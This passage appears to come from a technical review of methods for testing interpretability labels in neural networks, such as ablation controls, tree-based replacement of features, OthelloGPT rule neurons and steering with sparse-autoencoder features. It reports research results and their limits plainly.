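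They used this method to test GPT-4's explanations of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the highest-scoring explanations, and even these fit only moderately well. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that matched their explanation, and the explanations matched half of the phrases on which the neurons fired.

For the causal test, Huang, Geiger and colleagues chose groups of neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of their GPT-4 explanation, and by how much more strongly they responded to words for the concept than to other words. Exchanging the values of neurons chosen by explanation score worked about as well as exchanging those of random neurons, except for number concepts, where it worked somewhat better. Exchanging the values of neurons chosen by response worked far better than either.

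This last result is encouraging for one-split trees, which also select neurons by measured responses. However, the effects came from large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the researchers had to change the best-matching 20% of neurons to produce 80% of the effect, and they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

A removal test needs controls for both the feature and the output. For the feature, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares removing the chosen features with removing the same number of random ones. But many of the random features will already be off, so removing them does nothing. A fairer control uses features from the same layer that fire on the same inputs with similar strength.

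In the network's output, the edit should change what the label describes more than it changes anything else. A S and colleagues zeroed single features in their molecule-building network and found that, for the clearest ones, probes lost 8 to 23 times as much accuracy on the target property as on other properties. This comparison helps rule out general damage, but because it measures only probe accuracy, it doesn't show whether the edits change which molecules the network builds.

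The direction of an edit also matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one feature matched the true one closely but pointed the opposite way. Increasing it had exactly zero effect because the model cut off negative outputs. It is easy to make the same mistake of increasing an activation when the tree predicts "yes" below the threshold.

The choice of inputs can also hide an effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, so a test on the strongest firings alone would miss most of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that a feature may affect the output differently in different contexts. A test should therefore cover weak and strong firings across varied inputs.

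### Replacing the feature with the tree's prediction

Removing a feature can show that it matters to the network, but not that the tree captures what matters about it. To test the tree's description, researchers replace the feature's activation on each input with the tree's prediction and check how well the network still works. A regression tree predicts an activation value directly. For a yes-or-no tree, the researcher has to choose an "on" value and an "off" value, such as the average activation in each case.

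One can score the result by how much of the damage from removal the tree repairs:

*share recovered = (errors after removal − errors after replacement) / (errors after removal − original errors)*

Suppose that removing the feature in the running example causes 70 extra errors, all on the 200 inputs where it fires. Each missed firing then causes 0.35 extra errors on average. Suppose each false firing causes the same number. The rule based on A misses 20 firings and adds 70 false ones, so replacing the feature with this rule causes 90 × 0.35 = 31.5 extra errors, which is 55% fewer than removing the feature. The rule "the feature fires when B is true" misses no firings but adds 800 false ones, so it causes 280 extra errors, four times as many as removing the feature.

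If false activations were harmless, A would recover 90% and B would recover 100%. F1 weights false and missed activations equally, but they may not affect the network equally.

The main control is to remove the same features on the same inputs. If the network works just as well without them, a successful replacement is not evidence that it uses the descriptor. A stricter control shuffles the tree's predictions among the inputs, which preserves the number and strength of the activations but breaks their link to the descriptor.

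### From a bag of heuristics to rule-based neurons

Researchers ran all the internal tests on a version of OthelloGPT that plays on the standard 8 by 8 board and has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The work began with a 2024 report that described the network as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, and the network then needs more layers to work out the correct board.

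The report also found 610 neurons that matched groups of board patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Each group contained the patterns that make one particular move legal. Removing such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves, but removing them in layer 7, the last layer, raised the move's probability by 15%. Neurons that fit the same kind of description can therefore have opposite effects, which no tree fitted to their firing could reveal.

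Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a regression tree of depth four to positions from 6,000 games. In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Trees that used the network's internal record of the board performed about as well as those that used the true board.

The trees beat two simpler methods that used the same descriptors. They had higher R² than lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps only a few variables, and higher F1 than RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules. The descriptors the trees chose also agreed best with the squares that each neuron's incoming weights pick out. This agreement is useful extra evidence about what the neurons respond to, because it comes partly from the weights instead of the firing patterns.

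In the replacement test, Singh and colleagues swapped the neurons with an R² above 0.7 for their trees in more and more layers, working from either end of the network but leaving out layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their averages instead sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6.

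This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that the trees capture most of what the neurons contribute. But the test covered only neurons that the trees already predicted well. The trees also received the true board, so they may have corrected some of the network's mistakes.

The researchers then tested specific rules by removing neurons. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly assigned one pattern as the target and the other as the control. They used the trees to find every neuron that should fire for the target pattern. They then set those neurons to zero in two groups of positions, one with only the target pattern and one with only the control pattern.

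This control is well designed because both groups involve the same move, the same removed neurons, and patterns equally far from the centre of the board, but differ in why the move is legal.

| Effect on the legal move | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
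| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% of original probability | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

A logit is the score that the network converts into a probability. Lowering a move's logit by 1.61 cuts its odds to about a fifth, and lowering it by 0.72 cuts them to about half. The 48 squares exclude the 12 around the four starting discs. Singh and colleagues added the 48-square analysis after finding weak results near the centre, so the figures for all 60 squares are the fairer summary. At the 1% level, the target effect is about four times the control effect for all 60 squares and ten times for the 48.

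The 1% level is a demanding standard. In one example position, a legal move had a logit of 8.56 and illegal moves had logits of about 2.19. If the legal move's logit fell to 2.19, the move would keep about 0.2% of its original probability. To fall below 1%, the move must therefore lose nearly all the probability that distinguishes it from an illegal one.

Even so, the effect is incomplete. Across all 60 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in 71% of target cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also predicts the move in ways their trees missed. For example, a depth-four tree can't express a rule with five conditions, and the method doesn't cover attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence.

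The backup probably lies in how the network works out legal moves from the board, rather than in a spare copy of the board. When the researchers erased the directions that linear probes use to read the board after layer 5, the accuracy of newly trained probes fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes. A second copy would have to be in a form that linear probes can't read.

The control effect is also well above zero. Many neurons respond to several patterns that make the same move legal, so some of the neurons removed for the target pattern probably fire for the control pattern too.

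Given these results, a small effect from removing one feature doesn't refute its tree's label, because other features may serve the same function. Removing a group of features with related labels, as Zhang did for one Othello square, is a better test.

A 2025 student project tested whether individual neurons carry out hand-written rules for flipping discs, such as "one disc flips on the way up to this square". The project assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was clearly higher when the rule held. It then set all the other neurons to their average activations and used probes to check whether the network's internal representation of the board still showed the right flips. In most layers, the result was no better than with every neuron set to its average. It was better only in later layers, where many neurons matched the rules and so were left unchanged.

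The student considered this only mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account, because the project tested just one set of rules. The result is compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that the network needed the neurons that matched a rule, at least in part, since they removed those neurons, whereas the student kept only the matching neurons and found that they were not enough.

### Interpretability and steering

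People often label features to steer a language model, which means raising a feature's activation to push the text towards a concept. If a good label described what a feature does, more interpretable features should be better for steering.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted which new texts would activate those features. They scored steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

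Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores, which compares every pair of autoencoders, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, but close to zero or slightly negative among those with 520 or more. The scores are averages over whole autoencoders, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular well-labelled feature will work for steering.

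Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by distinguishing input features, whose label describes what activates them, from output features, whose label describes what they make the model write. Few features score highly on both. One input feature fired on the word "primary", but raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from that word. An output feature for "hair" produced fluent text about hair, although the words that activated it most were unrelated to hair. A one-split tree with word descriptors would easily name the first feature but probably miss what the second one does.

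Arad and colleagues measured each feature's effect on the next word and discarded features with little effect, which made steering two to three times as successful. Wang and colleagues used a similar filter and raised the three models' average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, out of a maximum of 2. The percentage gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.07).

The paper concludes that interpretability has little or no bearing on steering among the most effective features. The result doesn't fully support this, because an autoencoder that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain. A more interpretable autoencoder could gain less and still steer better after the filter.

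*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that interpretable features have a surprisingly strong causal effect on a model's predictions when researchers label them differently from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions. With the new labels, steering worked about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Poor labels may therefore partly explain why the link between interpretability and steering is weak.
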